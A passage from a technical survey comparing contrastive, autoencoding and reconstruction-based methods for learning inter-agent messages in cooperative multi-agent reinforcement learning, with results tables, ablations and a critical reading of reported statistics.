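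To train the message head, each agent keeps a buffer of the messages it has sent and received in several parallel copies of the environment. It scales every message to length one and computes the multi-positive loss described earlier. The contrastive loss trains only the message head, and the reward trains the rest of the network.

Robot 1's gradient can change only robot 1's own messages, because the messages it receives are stored in its buffer as fixed numbers. Robot 1 therefore moves its messages towards those of robots 2 and 3, and those robots separately move theirs towards robot 1's. No robot needs another's observations, whereas COLA must collect all observations in one place during training. But CACL requires the time and episode of each message, and messages from several episodes at once. Real robots that work one shift at a time would have to store messages that older versions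 of their networks produced in earlier shifts.

Each message has only four numbers, all positive, so the cosine similarity of two messages cannot fall below zero, and at most four messages can be mutually perpendicular. Lo and colleagues ran 12 copies of the environment in parallel, so messages from 12 unrelated episodes cannot all be perpendicular. The loss also ignores a message's magnitude, so it treats (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4) as identical, although a teammate that receives the raw numbers can tell them apart.

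The window can lead an agent to encode information that only it observes. With three robots and a window of 11 steps, 10 of a message's 32 positives are the sender's own messages from neighbouring steps. If a blocked aisle stays in robot 3's view for several steps, encoding it helps robot 3's messages match those 10, even if no other robot sees the aisle. The remaining 22 positives come from teammates and favour encoding what the robots have in common.

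### Autoencoded messages

The main alternative is AEComm, by Lin and colleagues, which trains each agent to summarise its own observation. A network compresses the agent's encoded observation into a short discrete message, and a decoder reconstructs the encoded observation from that message. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error, which does not depend on teammates' messages. The decoder is not needed after training.

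The two methods keep different information when messages are short. Suppose a message can hold 4 bits, and robot 1 sees the shelf (3 bits), the door (1 bit) and its battery level (3 bits). An autoencoder keeps whichever 4 bits reduce the reconstruction error most, which could be the battery and the door. Alignment with robot 2 favours the shelf and the door, because robot 2 sees both. The autoencoder works better for robot 3, because its training rewards encoding the blocked aisle as much as it rewards encoding anything else of similar size in the view, while alignment with the other robots does not reward encoding the aisle. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents communicate what they see indiscriminately, and that the method may fail where agents must be selective.

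AEComm agents may also use different messages for the same thing. Lo and colleagues argue that a common code makes learning easier because the group has only one code to learn. That is sound in general, but their architecture benefits little from a common code. Each agent joins the messages it receives into a list, so its network has separate weights for each sender, and what it learns about robot 2's messages does not automatically apply to robot 3's. A network that processed each message with the same weights would benefit more.

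AEComm was already a strong baseline when CACL appeared. Lin and colleagues compared AEComm with agents that had no communication channel and with agents that learned what to send from the reward. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals over ten seeds.

| Task | No messages | Messages learned from reward | AEComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the photograph that the other agent sees (reward) | 0.082 ± 0.009 | 0.099 ± 0.013 | 0.348 ± 0.041 |
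| Opening a red door before a blue one (reward) | 0.123 ± 0.096 | 0.174 ± 0.009 | 0.984 ± 0.002 |
| Find-Goal (steps, fewer is better) | 169.0 ± 26.8 | 184.8 ± 25.2 | 103.5 ± 20.2 |

In the door task, ten bits per message were enough for near-perfect play. An agent that saw the red door open sent a recognisable message, and its partner then opened the blue one.

### CACL on three tasks

Lo and colleagues tested CACL with six random seeds on three grid games. In Traffic-Junction, five cars cross an intersection, and each can only accelerate or brake. In Predator-Prey, the pursuit game from the window tests, agents see only the nine cells around them and must block all four sides of a prey to catch it. In Find-Goal, three agents search a 15 × 15 grid with obstacles for one goal cell. Lo and colleagues reduced the field of view from 7 × 7 cells in the original game to 3 × 3, so an agent sees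 at most 4% of the grid.

All methods used the same architecture, and those that communicated sent messages of four continuous numbers, so AEComm did not use its original discrete messages. Two further baselines were DIAL, which passes gradients from the receiver back through the message into the sender's network, and positive listening, which trains agents to act differently when they receive messages than when the messages are zeroed out.

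CACL learned fastest and finished best in all three games. Its lead was smallest in Traffic-Junction, where agents without messages already did well, and largest in Find-Goal, where agents without messages did worst. The paper reports the results for these two games only as learning curves. For Predator-Prey, it also gives counts from the final evaluation, which ran ten episodes for each of the six seeds.

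| Method | No prey caught | One caught | Both caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 36.7% ± 7.5 | 15.0% ± 3.6 | 48.3% ± 6.8 |
| DIAL | 63.3% ± 7.6 | 3.3% ± 1.2 | 33.3% ± 7.9 |
| Positive listening | 50.0% ± 8.3 | 0% | 50.0% ± 8.6 |
| AEComm | 41.7% ± 7.5 | 6.7% ± 1.8 | 51.7% ± 7.6 |
| CACL | 33.3% ± 7.9 | 0% | 66.7% ± 7.9 |

CACL's teams caught both prey in 40 of 60 episodes, compared with 31 for AEComm's teams and 29 for teams without messages. CACL's teams caught neither prey about as often as teams without messages did, so their gain came mostly from episodes in which teams without messages caught only one.

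The figures after ± cannot be standard deviations over the six seeds, as Lo and colleagues describe them, because each seed's success rate is a multiple of 10%, and no six such rates average 66.7% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The figures fit if each is the standard deviation divided by six. The standard deviation for CACL would then be about 47 points, which is possible only if four training runs caught both prey in every episode and two never caught any. The same correction gives about 46 points for AEComm and 41 for agents without messages. CACL's advantage over AEComm in this game would then amount to roughly one more successful training run out of six, which could easily be luck. The evidence from Find-Goal is stronger, because the gap between the curves is wide there.

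### SCALE-COMM

Abouelyazid and Hammad combine cross-agent alignment with four other losses. They chose the weights with a coarse grid search.

| Loss term | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-agent contrast | 1.0 | Pulls a message towards the encodings of teammates in similar situations |
| Nearest-neighbour contrast | 0.5 | Pulls a message towards the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and away from a queue of past encodings |
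| Temporal prediction | 0.8 | Makes a message predictive of the same agent's encoding some steps later |
| Prototype distillation | 0.3 | Pulls a message towards one of a limited number of learned vectors, the prototypes |
| Invariance | 0.2 | Combines four smaller penalties on differences between copies, successive steps and network layers |

The prototypes serve a similar purpose to COLA's codes. If "aisle blocked" always maps to the same prototype, a continuous message behaves almost like a word. The prototype loss alone could lead to collapse, because assigning every message confidently to one prototype would also make the loss small unless the targets were balanced. The two contrastive terms counteract this by pushing messages from different situations apart.

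Abouelyazid and Hammad report results from five seeds on games with the same names as those in Lo and colleagues' test. Agents using SCALE-COMM finished Find-Goal in about 120 steps, compared with about 140 for a version of CACL that also used reward gradients, about 175 for CACL alone, and about 215 for AEComm. In Traffic-Junction, agents using SCALE-COMM succeeded in more than 99% of episodes. These results, from a different research group, support the earlier finding that CACL beats AEComm in Find-Goal.

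The Predator-Prey results in the two papers are not comparable. SCALE-COMM reached an average reward of about 35, but a team that catches both prey in Lo and colleagues' version earns at most 20 points, so the newer experiment must have used a different reward or game.

Abouelyazid and Hammad report that SCALE-COMM agents pass no explicit messages at run time. Each agent's policy receives the agent's own encoding and a weighted summary of the tasks open to it, and neither contains anything from a teammate. The "message" is a projection of the agent's own encoding, and the training losses shape this projection. All agents share one encoder, so two agents with identical observations always produce identical messages, with or without a contrastive loss. CACL, in contrast, has to achieve this agreement between separately trained networks.

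This complicates the result in Find-Goal, which Lo and colleagues chose because an agent that finds the goal can direct the others to it. If SCALE-COMM's agents played it without exchanging messages, they could only have beaten CACL by searching and navigating better. Their 55-step lead would then be evidence that the five losses improve perception rather than communication. SCALE-COMM also took 77% more runtime and 82% more processor use on average than the simpler self-supervised methods in the comparison.

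### Separating alignment from exchange

Nomura, Aoki and colleagues (2025) test how much the message exchange itself contributes in *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination*. Two agents jointly steer a point along a star-shaped curve. Each sees one coordinate exactly and the other only as a bin, with the number of bins varying from infinitely many to one. With one bin, an agent sees nothing of the other coordinate, so the agents' current views share no variable.

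In Nomura and colleagues' method, each agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how its observations will develop, and derives a two-number message from it. The theory requires each agent to compare its probability distribution over messages with its partner's, but agents exchange only samples, so the method estimates the comparison with InfoNCE, using received messages as positives. When acting, an agent runs its world model once with its own recent messages and once with its partner's, and keeps whichever better explains its past observations.

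When views were limited, the aligned agents coordinated better than agents with separate models, and the gap grew as the number of bins fell. A centralised version in which both agents' internal states fed one message model did even better. Nomura and colleagues then switched off the exchange in the trained agents. This made little difference with two or more bins, but exchanging messages clearly helped with one bin. Most of the benefit therefore came from training with an aligned message space, and the messages themselves mattered only when each agent lacked something that the other could see.

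The test used only two agents and three seeds, and its policies imitate expert demonstrations instead of learning from reward. It still offers a plausible explanation of how SCALE-COMM could do well without sending anything.

### Reconstructing observations from everyone's messages

Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the autoencoder in a way that involves teammates. Agent $i$ reconstructs its own observation $x_i$ from the messages of all $N$ agents, and maximises

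$$J_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_i(x_i \mid m_1, \dots, m_N)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q_i(m_i \mid x_i)\,\Vert\,P(m_i)\big).$$

$Q_i$ is the network that chooses the message, and the second term limits how much information the message contains by keeping it close to a fixed distribution. AEComm is the special case that omits the second term and has each agent decode only its own message.

This objective can make the agents' messages less aligned. If robot 2's message already reveals that the door is closed, robot 1 can reconstruct the door from it and use its own message for something else, such as the shelf or its battery. The contrastive loss instead rewards both robots for sending the same information.

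In one of Yoshida and Taniguchi's experiments, two agents each choose left or right. Only one of them sees which is correct, while the other always receives the same blank observation. Each agent is rewarded only for its own choice, so the informed agent gains nothing by helping. With the new objective, the pair received close to the maximum reward, about as much as agents that share observations. Agents that learned messages from reward did no better than agents without a communication channel. A purely cross-agent contrastive loss would also fail here, because the blank observation has no mutual information with the answer, so alignment would not train the informed agent's message to reveal it.

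They also replaced the trained agents' messages with random values or zeros, and performance dropped sharply. This is direct evidence that the agents relied on the messages. The same check would be useful alongside the benchmark results for CACL and SCALE-COMM.

All these messages describe only the sender's current observation, except in Nomura and colleagues' method. In *Dreamer-CPC*, Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2026) compute messages from the state of a world model that summarises the sender's history. They test the difference with a game called CatchApple, in which one agent watches an object fall but loses sight of it in one row. The other agent must move to the correct column before it can see where the object lands.

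Over ten runs, the new method had a typical return of 28.5, compared with 5.5 for the version that uses only current observations and 5.9 for agents without messages. Agents that simply shared their observations had a return of 38.2. Takayama and colleagues tested only two agents in two small games. They did not compare the method with CACL or examine what the messages contained.

The message format mattered as well. In a second game, the sender has to identify one of 16 cells, which takes 4 bits. A single symbol from a vocabulary of 20 has enough capacity for this, but agents earned only 19.7 with it, compared with 39.9 when they sent four symbols, each from a vocabulary of five. Capacity is evidently not the only constraint, since a message made of several parts seems easier to learn.

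A designer can also supply the agents' common language. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to describe their observations in a simple invented language, with phrases such as "Prey North". A contrastive loss aligns these descriptions with the agents' joint observations. On five tasks with seven runs each, these agents outperformed agents with autoencoded messages while sending an average of 1.19 symbols instead of two decimal numbers. Sending the complete raw observation worked worse than using the language, although it contains more information. Training requires a program that writes correct descriptions, so someone has to decide in advance what the descriptions should include.

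### Limited bandwidth

Radio links between robots have limited capacity, and methods differ in how they use it. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, define a common budget per agent and time step,

$$\sigma \times k \times d \le \beta ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the team that an agent transmits to, $k$ the number of communication rounds and $d$ the number of values in a message. CACL broadcasts four values once to everyone, so it needs a budget of 4. An agent that sends 16 values to half the team needs 8.

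Many methods use the same vector as the message and as the policy's internal representation, so shrinking the message also weakens the policy. Canesse and colleagues designed SLIM to give messages their own small encoder. They tested message budgets from 1 to 64 on three families of tasks, with four seeds. SLIM lost little as the budget fell, apart from a minor drop in Traffic Junction, while most of the other methods degraded quickly. CACL's message head similarly separates the message from the policy's representation, which may explain why four numbers suffice, but the SLIM experiments did not include a contrastive method. SLIM also stores past messages, which helped in a game with stationary prey because old sightings stay correct.

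Counting the values in a message is a crude measure of its size, because one 32-bit number can hold more information than a ten-bit AEComm message. Canesse and colleagues acknowledge that their budget leaves out rounding, delays and lost packets.

Duan and Yu (2025), in *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that simply cutting the number of values in messages hurts teams that communicate over a learned network of links. They instead draw each message from a learned distribution and penalise that distribution for departing from an uninformative one. This matched or beat the methods they compared it with while using 67–83% fewer values. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, convert messages to discrete codes and let agents decide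 when to send one, which cut bandwidth by 71.4%. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), however, team performance fell as a standard lossy compression became stronger, even when agents trained with it.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) warns that compressed messages may fail on channels that lose data. Alignment can help when several agents observe the same thing. When three robots see the same closed door, their aligned messages use twelve numbers to convey a single bit, which is wasteful, but the team can lose any two of the three messages and still have the information. The blocked aisle has no such backup, because only robot 3 can report it.

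## Training against masked teammates or the full state

Cross-agent alignment trains robot 1's encoding to match a teammate's encoding or message from about the same moment, which favours only information that both robots have. Several other methods also learn from the team's joint experience but use different targets: the hidden encoding of a masked agent, the full state, teammates' actual observations and actions, or another stretch of the same episode. Each of these targets preserves something that plain alignment discards, and each needs different data during training.

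### Rebuilding a masked agent's encoding

*MA2CL* (Song, Feng and colleagues, 2023), short for Multi-Agent Masked Attentive Contrastive Learning, treats the team's observations at one time step as a sequence and trains a network to reconstruct a masked agent's entry. It samples a time step from stored experience and masks a randomly chosen agent by replacing its observation and action with those from the previous step. The policy's encoder encodes this altered set, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder, similar to COLA's teacher, encodes the original. An attention network takes the altered encodings, together with every agent's action and identity, and outputs a reconstructed encoding $\hat y_i$ for the masked agent $i$.

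The loss compares $\hat y_i$ with the encodings $y_1, \dots, y_N$ that the slow copy computed for all $N$ agents:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i \log \frac{\exp(\hat y_i^\top W y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\hat y_i^\top W y_j)} .$$

$M_i$ is 1 for masked agents and 0 for the rest, and $W$ is a learned matrix. The positive is the masked agent's true encoding, and the negatives are its teammates' encodings from the same step, which COLA and CACL use as positives.

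This choice of negatives changes which variables the loss favours. If robot 1 is masked, there are three candidates, so guessing gives a loss of ln 3, about 1.10.

| What the encodings contain | Candidates that the rebuilt encoding can rule out | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Door | None, because all three robots see the same door | 1.10 |
| Shelf and door | Robot 3, which cannot see the shelf | 0.69 |
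| Shelf, door and battery level | Robots 2 and 3, if their charge differs from robot 1's last reading | Near 0 |

The door, the only variable left after aligning all three robots, does not help at all here, but the shelf does. Robot 1's encoding of the shelf can be rebuilt only if robot 2 encodes the shelf too. Even the battery helps, because its previous reading almost equals the current one. If each observation includes the observer's identity number, an encoder can also bring the loss close to zero by representing only that number.

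Song and colleagues added this loss to two algorithms and ran each test with five random seeds. In MAPPO, each agent's encoder reads only that agent's observation, while the encoder in the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) reads all observations, so its agents depend on one another's observations even when they act. The MAPPO results are therefore more relevant to robots that act separately. The main comparison was with MAJOR, which jointly predicts the next encodings of all agents.

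In one benchmark, four simulated drones, each with a 64 × 48 camera image, had to line up with one another or stay near a leader. Added to MAT, the new loss gave the highest reward in three of four drone tasks and tied in the fourth. It beat plain MAT on all eight tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated body, and beat MAJOR on seven. It also led on nine of twelve StarCraft II maps. Added to MAPPO, it led in all four drone tasks and on all twelve maps. Song and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger with MAPPO because its encoder sees only one agent's view, which leaves more unused information to extract. They report these comparisons as curves, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

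Ablations on a drone task tested teammates' observations and past observations as separate sources of information. When the masked drone's observation was replaced with zeros instead of its previous observation, the network could reconstruct it only from the teammates' observations, and the method still beat the baselines. When all four drones' observations were replaced with their previous ones, the network could only extrapolate from the past. This version also beat the baselines, though it did slightly worse than masking one drone. Either source alone was therefore enough for a gain, but the best version used both.

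### Matching the full state

Even combined, teammates' encodings may omit something the team needs. During training in a simulator, the full state is available and can serve as the target instead. *TACTIC* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make teams robust to changes in how far each agent can see.

The sight range dilemma is that agents that see little cannot coordinate well, while agents that see a lot receive so much irrelevant detail that they learn slowly. *Complementary Attention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shao, 2023) addresses this by strengthening an agent's attention to the entities that matter most for its action and compressing the rest into brief messages. A policy trained with one sight range also often fails when the range is different at execution, for instance because smoke surrounds a rescue robot.

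TACTIC pre-trains communication on recorded episodes before any agent learns the task. For each agent, the method rewrites the state from that agent's perspective, keeping all the information. This is the egocentric state. An encoder turns it into a target vector $\hat z_i$. The method then draws a random sight range and deletes everything in the egocentric state beyond it, which simulates a partial observation. A second network turns each partial observation into messages, and a third, the integrator, combines an agent's partial observation with the messages it receives into a vector $z_i$. Pre-training minimises

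$$L = L_{\text{GIA}} + L_{\text{FIA}} + \alpha L_{\text{recon}} + \beta L_{\text{dyn}} .$$

The contrastive loss $L_{\text{GIA}}$ aligns the target vectors of different agents, and $L_{\text{FIA}}$ aligns each agent's $z_i$ with its target $\hat z_i$. In both losses, vectors from the same episode and within a short window are positives, while vectors from other episodes or distant times are negatives. A separate threshold for negatives lets the method leave moderately distant steps out of both groups, so it can avoid the abrupt cutoff of CACL's window. $L_{\text{recon}}$ trains a decoder to recover the egocentric state from either vector. $L_{\text{dyn}}$ trains networks to predict the next vector from the current one and the actions, and to recover the action from two successive vectors.

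Robot 1 sees the shelf and the door, but its target also includes the blocked aisle. Its integrator can fully match the target only if robot 3's message identifies which of the four aisles is blocked. Training therefore favours keeping those 2 bits, which alignment between robots 1 and 3 would remove.

After pre-training, TACTIC freezes the message network and the integrator and trains QMIX on top of them. Each agent's action network reads $z_i$ and the agent's last action, not the raw observation, so it cannot recover anything that pre-training dropped. This may explain why the last two losses, $L_{\text{recon}}$ and $L_{\text{dyn}}$, matter. Each egocentric state contains the whole state, so agents' target vectors can differ only in perspective, and perfect alignment through $L_{\text{GIA}}$ would erase the information about where each agent is. Reconstructing the egocentric state and predicting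 the agent's own action both require that information. In the ablation, removing either of these two losses made little difference, but removing both lowered performance markedly. The ablation did not include a version without the contrastive losses, so the contribution of the contrastive losses is unknown.

The experiments used SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft benchmark with random team compositions and starting positions. They included three unit families and teams of 5, 10 and 20, with five seeds. Yu and colleagues trained policies with each unit's normal sight range multiplied by 0.2, 1 or 5, then tested them with multipliers from 0.2 to 5.

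The baselines, QMIX and three variants with communication, did reasonably well only when the training and test ranges were close. With five Terran units, a TACTIC policy trained at a ratio of 0.2 won 41% of battles at a ratio of 5, while every baseline won fewer than 10%. Yu and colleagues report the same pattern with the two ranges swapped and on the other maps, and the baselines were even more sensitive to the difference in ranges when teams were larger. TACTIC also learned at least as fast as QMIX in every setting, and its advantage was greatest at the ratio of 0.2.

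However, the comparison does not show how much of the robustness comes from the full-state target, because TACTIC's communication networks were trained on randomly varied sight ranges, whereas each baseline was trained at a single range. A QMIX baseline trained at varied ranges would separate the effect of the target from the effect of the varied ranges.

Yu and colleagues call the method task-agnostic because pre-training uses no reward, but they still trained new communication networks for every combination of map and team size. The pre-training data are easy to collect: networks pre-trained on 6,000 episodes of random actions did only slightly worse than those pre-trained on early QMIX exploration. *Generalising Multi-Agent Cooperation through Task-Agnostic Communication* (Jayalath, Morad and Prorok, 2024) also pre-trains communication without reward, but with an autoencoder for sets of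 observations instead of a contrastive loss.

### Reconstructing what others see and do

A third kind of target is the teammates' raw data. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train one agent to cope with others whose behaviour it does not know in advance. The other agents follow policies from a fixed set of ten and do not learn. This setting is simpler than one where the whole team learns together, but the agent still has only its own view when it acts.

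Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), uses a recurrent encoder that reads the agent's own observations and past actions and outputs a vector $z_t$. A decoder must predict from $z_t$ what the other agents currently observe, $o_t^{-1}$, and what they do, $a_t^{-1}$. The loss over an episode of $H$ steps is

$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\lVert f^{o}(z_t) - o_t^{-1}\rVert^2 - \log f^{\pi}(a_t^{-1} \mid z_t)\Big],$$

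where $f^o$ and $f^\pi$ are the decoder's two outputs. AEComm's agents reconstruct their own observations, whereas LIAM's agent reconstructs somebody else's. The policy receives $z_t$ along with the agent's own observation, and the reward does not train the encoder. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder.

In one of the three test games, two agents can send each other messages, and each must reach a landmark of its own colour but sees only the other's colour. The agent's own colour appears in its partner's observation, so LIAM must infer it to reconstruct that observation. In one episode, the agent first gave all three colours about the same value. By step 7 it had wrongly settled on blue and moved towards the blue landmark. It then sent several different messages, observed its partner's reactions, and turned to the red landmark. Averaged over episodes, the reconstructed colour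 was correct more than 90% of the time after ten steps.

Simply aligning current observations would not help at the start, for the same reason as in COLA's Cooperative Pantomime task. LIAM's target keeps whatever the agent's history reveals about another agent's private view. LIAM fails if the other agents' actions never affect what the agent observes, because the encoder then learns only an average over their possible behaviours, as Papoudakis and colleagues acknowledge.

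The same paper contains the cleanest comparison of reconstructive and contrastive targets. Its contrastive baseline, CARL, uses the same data. A second encoder takes the other agents' observations and actions as input, and an InfoNCE loss matches the two encodings from the same step of the same episode, using the same step of other episodes as negatives.

LIAM earned higher returns than CARL in all three games. In each game, LIAM's results were closer to those of an agent that sees the others' data while acting than to those of an agent that doesn't model the others. Papoudakis and colleagues explain CARL's weakness using a foraging game on a 20 × 20 grid. When one agent sees the other in a particular cell, that position alone is enough to match the two encodings, so training does little to make the encoder represent anything else.

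The arithmetic supports this explanation. The training batch apparently held ten episodes, one for each parallel environment, so InfoNCE's lower bound on mutual information could not exceed log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits. One agent's position among 400 cells can supply up to 8.6 bits. The reconstruction loss, by contrast, stays high until the encoder also captures the other agent's remaining observations and its action. The paper does not test more negatives or negatives from the same episode, either of which would have made the contrastive task harder.

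### Learning only from the agent's own view

A robot that works beside a person cannot record what the person sees, even during training. *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Chang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses only the agent's own observations. Its method, CLAM, treats two random stretches of one episode as a positive pair, after replacing some steps in one of them with zeros. Stretches from other episodes are negatives. An attention-based encoder turns each stretch into a vector, and the policy receives the encoder's vector for the episode so far, together with the current observation.

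CLAM contrasts across time, not across agents, like the goal-reaching method described earlier, which matches an action with a goal the team later reaches. Its loss encourages the encoder to represent whatever stays constant within an episode and differs between episodes. In these experiments, that includes the other agents' policy, which they draw once per episode from a set of ten. It also includes the level's layout, so an encoder could match two stretches of an episode by the position of uncollected apples alone. About one in ten negatives comes from an episode in which the other agents use the same policy, and the loss pushes those representations apart too.

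In a pursuit game, the encodings nevertheless formed clusters by policy, and the clusters of two policies that behaved alike overlapped. A classifier given the current observation and CLAM's vector correctly predicted the other agents' actions about 50% of the time after 10 steps and more than 70% after 30. A classifier given only the current observation stayed below 50%.

Over five seeds, CLAM had the highest returns in all four test settings, at least 28% above those of an agent that did not model the others, and LIAM came second. This does not necessarily contradict CARL's weaker results against LIAM, because the two comparisons do not isolate the effect of the loss function. CLAM's encoder uses attention, while LIAM's is recurrent, and replacing CLAM's attention-based pooling with a simple average lowered its scores. Ma and colleagues did not test their encoder with LIAM's reconstruction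 loss.

| Method | What the target adds beyond plain alignment | Data needed in training |
|---|---|---|
| MA2CL | Variables that only some teammates share, or that an agent's last observation reveals | All agents' observations and actions |
| TACTIC | Variables that a single agent sees and can report | The full state, rewritten for each agent |
| LIAM | Whatever an agent's history reveals about others' private views and actions | The other agents' observations and actions |
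| CLAM | Lasting features of an episode, such as a partner's policy | The agent's own observations |

TACTIC has the richest target but needs a simulator or a fully instrumented laboratory. COLA already needs all agents' observations in one place, and MA2CL needs little beyond that except the actions. CLAM could train in a working warehouse, but its target gives no extra weight to changes during a shift, such as a door closing.

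### Using both kinds of target

*Representation Learning For Efficient Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2024) combines these losses in MAPO-LSO, whose agents exchange encodings before they act. One family of losses trains each agent's latent representation to predict every agent's observation, action and reward, and whether the episode continues. It also includes a contrastive loss between the encodings of an agent's observation and an altered copy of it. The second family contains a masked contrastive loss like MA2CL's and losses for predicting the next joint representation and recovering the actions.

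They tested the combination with four reinforcement learning algorithms on 23 simulated tasks. On average, it raised the final return by 35.68%. They also write that it matched the baselines' best return with 285.7% fewer samples, which is impossible. They may mean that the baselines needed about three or four times as many. The table gives normalised returns with standard deviations.

| Losses in use | Return |
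|---|---|
| All | 0.954 ± 0.046 |
| All except the masked contrastive loss | 0.887 ± 0.122 |
| Second family only | 0.847 ± 0.112 |
| First family only | 0.819 ± 0.198 |
| None | 0.598 ± 0.201 |

Either family alone recovered between 60% and 70% of the full gain, so their benefits overlap considerably. Because the first family mixes decoding with a contrastive loss, the table does not directly compare reconstruction with contrast. Pre-training with both families on 10,000 episodes of random behaviour raised returns by a further 21.0%, which agrees with TACTIC's finding that random data are good enough for pre-training.

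Song and colleagues replaced InfoNCE in MA2CL with a non-contrastive loss, which pulls the rebuilt encoding towards the true one without using negatives. Performance fell but stayed above the baseline, so rebuilding the masked agent helps even without contrast. *Sample-efficient multi-agent reinforcement learning with masked reconstruction* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) likewise adds a masked reconstruction task to QMIX and tests the method on eleven StarCraft scenarios.

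The better target may depend on the type of observation. LIAM outperformed CARL in games whose observations are short lists of numbers, nearly all of them relevant. In a camera image, most pixels have nothing to do with the other agents, but a reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally. Papoudakis and colleagues leave images to later work and suggest using a contrastive encoder such as CARL for them.

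## Combining the contrastive loss with the reward signal

A contrastive loss has to share a training run with the reward signal, and often a network too. Echchahed and Castro call any loss that runs jointly with the main reinforcement learning objective an auxiliary loss. If both losses train the encoder's weights $\theta$, each step changes them by a weighted sum of two gradients:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\nabla L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{con}}\big).$$

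Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the weight of the contrastive loss. A designer can remove the first term with a stop-gradient, which passes the encoding to Robot 1's policy but blocks the gradient from flowing back, so the policy cannot change the encoding.

### Which loss trains which weights

In COLA, the contrastive loss trains the student, which infers the code. The reward trains the agents' own networks and the small layer that reads the code. Xu and colleagues block the reward gradient at the code because the code is discrete. They could have let it through with the method Lin and colleagues use to pass AEComm's reconstruction gradient through discrete messages, which treats the rounding step as if it left its input unchanged. In the version of COLA whose student reads an agent's recurrent memory, a stop-gradient also keeps the contrastive loss from changing that memory.

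CACL splits the network at the message head. Lo and colleagues write the total loss as

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{CACL}}, \qquad \kappa = 0.5 .$$

No weight in the network receives gradients from both the contrastive loss and the reward, so the factor $\kappa$ acts more like a learning rate for the message head than a trade-off between two goals. The reward still influences the messages indirectly, because the message head reads the output of an encoder that only the reward trains. For example, robot 3 cannot send information about the blocked aisle until its encoder represents it.

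| Method | What the reward trains | What the contrastive loss trains | What the policy reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLA | The agents' networks and the mixing network or value estimator | The student that infers the code | Observation and code |
| CACL | Everything except the message head | The message head | Observation and received messages |
| CACL with DIAL | Everything, including teammates' message heads | The message head | Observation and received messages |
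| SCALE-COMM | The policy, and the encoder unless it is frozen | The encoder and prototypes | The agent's encoding and a summary of open tasks |

### Reward gradients through the messages

Suppose robot 3 reports a blocked aisle and robot 1 drives into it anyway. In DIAL, one of the baselines CACL was tested against, robot 1 computes how changing each number in the message would have changed its own loss, and passes this gradient back to robot 3's message head. The robots therefore have to exchange gradients during training, which plain CACL avoids.

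Lo and colleagues added DIAL to CACL and to AEComm in their three games. Both methods generally did worse with it, except in Find-Goal, where they did about the same. Lo and colleagues suggest that DIAL's gradients vary too much to optimise stably and may clash with the contrastive gradient, or that reward could not have improved the messages anyway. The architecture didn't put DIAL at a disadvantage, since they had sized the message-reading network to suit it.

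Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern with a different technique. They used reward to train an extra network that chose messages from the autoencoded representation. Performance fell in the photograph and door tasks and stayed about the same in Find-Goal. Training for up to a million iterations did not help, and neither did alternately freezing one component and training the other until its loss stabilised.

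Reward-trained vectors can still make good messages if they are large. In another test by Lin and colleagues, agents broadcast the whole last hidden layer of their policy networks and finished Find-Goal in 111.1 ± 26.1 steps, close to AEComm's 103.5 ± 20.2. When agents had to fit that layer into AEComm's ten-bit format, they needed 160 or 229 steps, depending on how they shortened it. The difficulty therefore seems to be learning short messages from reward.

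Abouelyazid and Hammad report a conflicting result. In the Find-Goal experiment described earlier, adding DIAL cut CACL's steps from about 175 to about 140 and AEComm's from about 215 to about 200.

Chance could account for part of the difference. Abouelyazid and Hammad ran five seeds, and even with ten, the 95% interval for AEComm in Lin and colleagues' experiments was 20 steps either way. Abouelyazid and Hammad's AEComm agents also took more than the 169 steps that agents without messages needed in Lin and colleagues' original game. Either their version of the game, whose field of view they do not state, was harder, or they trained the baselines less. If training was short, DIAL may have sped up learning without improving the final result.

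The weight $\kappa$ may also explain why the results differ. Once DIAL's gradients reach the message head, both losses update the same weights, so $\kappa$ sets a trade-off between them. Lo and colleagues chose 0.5 for CACL alone on Predator-Prey and report no separate search for the combination. A different balance might have removed the harm in their experiments or produced the gain in Abouelyazid and Hammad's.

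The papers at least agree that reward gradients do the least harm in Find-Goal. This may be because often only one agent sees the goal, and alignment gives that agent little incentive to encode something its teammates cannot see. A teammate that reaches the goal sooner earns reward, so a gradient from that teammate supplies the missing incentive. In Predator-Prey, four agents have to close in at the same moment and one agent's mistake spoils the reward for all of them, so a gradient through any single message is mostly noise.

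Keeping reward out of the message head is the safer default, because Lo and colleagues' result covers three games and two methods and agrees with earlier work by another group. Whether this also holds for Find-Goal is an open question. Running CACL with and without DIAL in one code base, at several values of $\kappa$ and several fields of view, would do much to settle it.

### When the losses interfere

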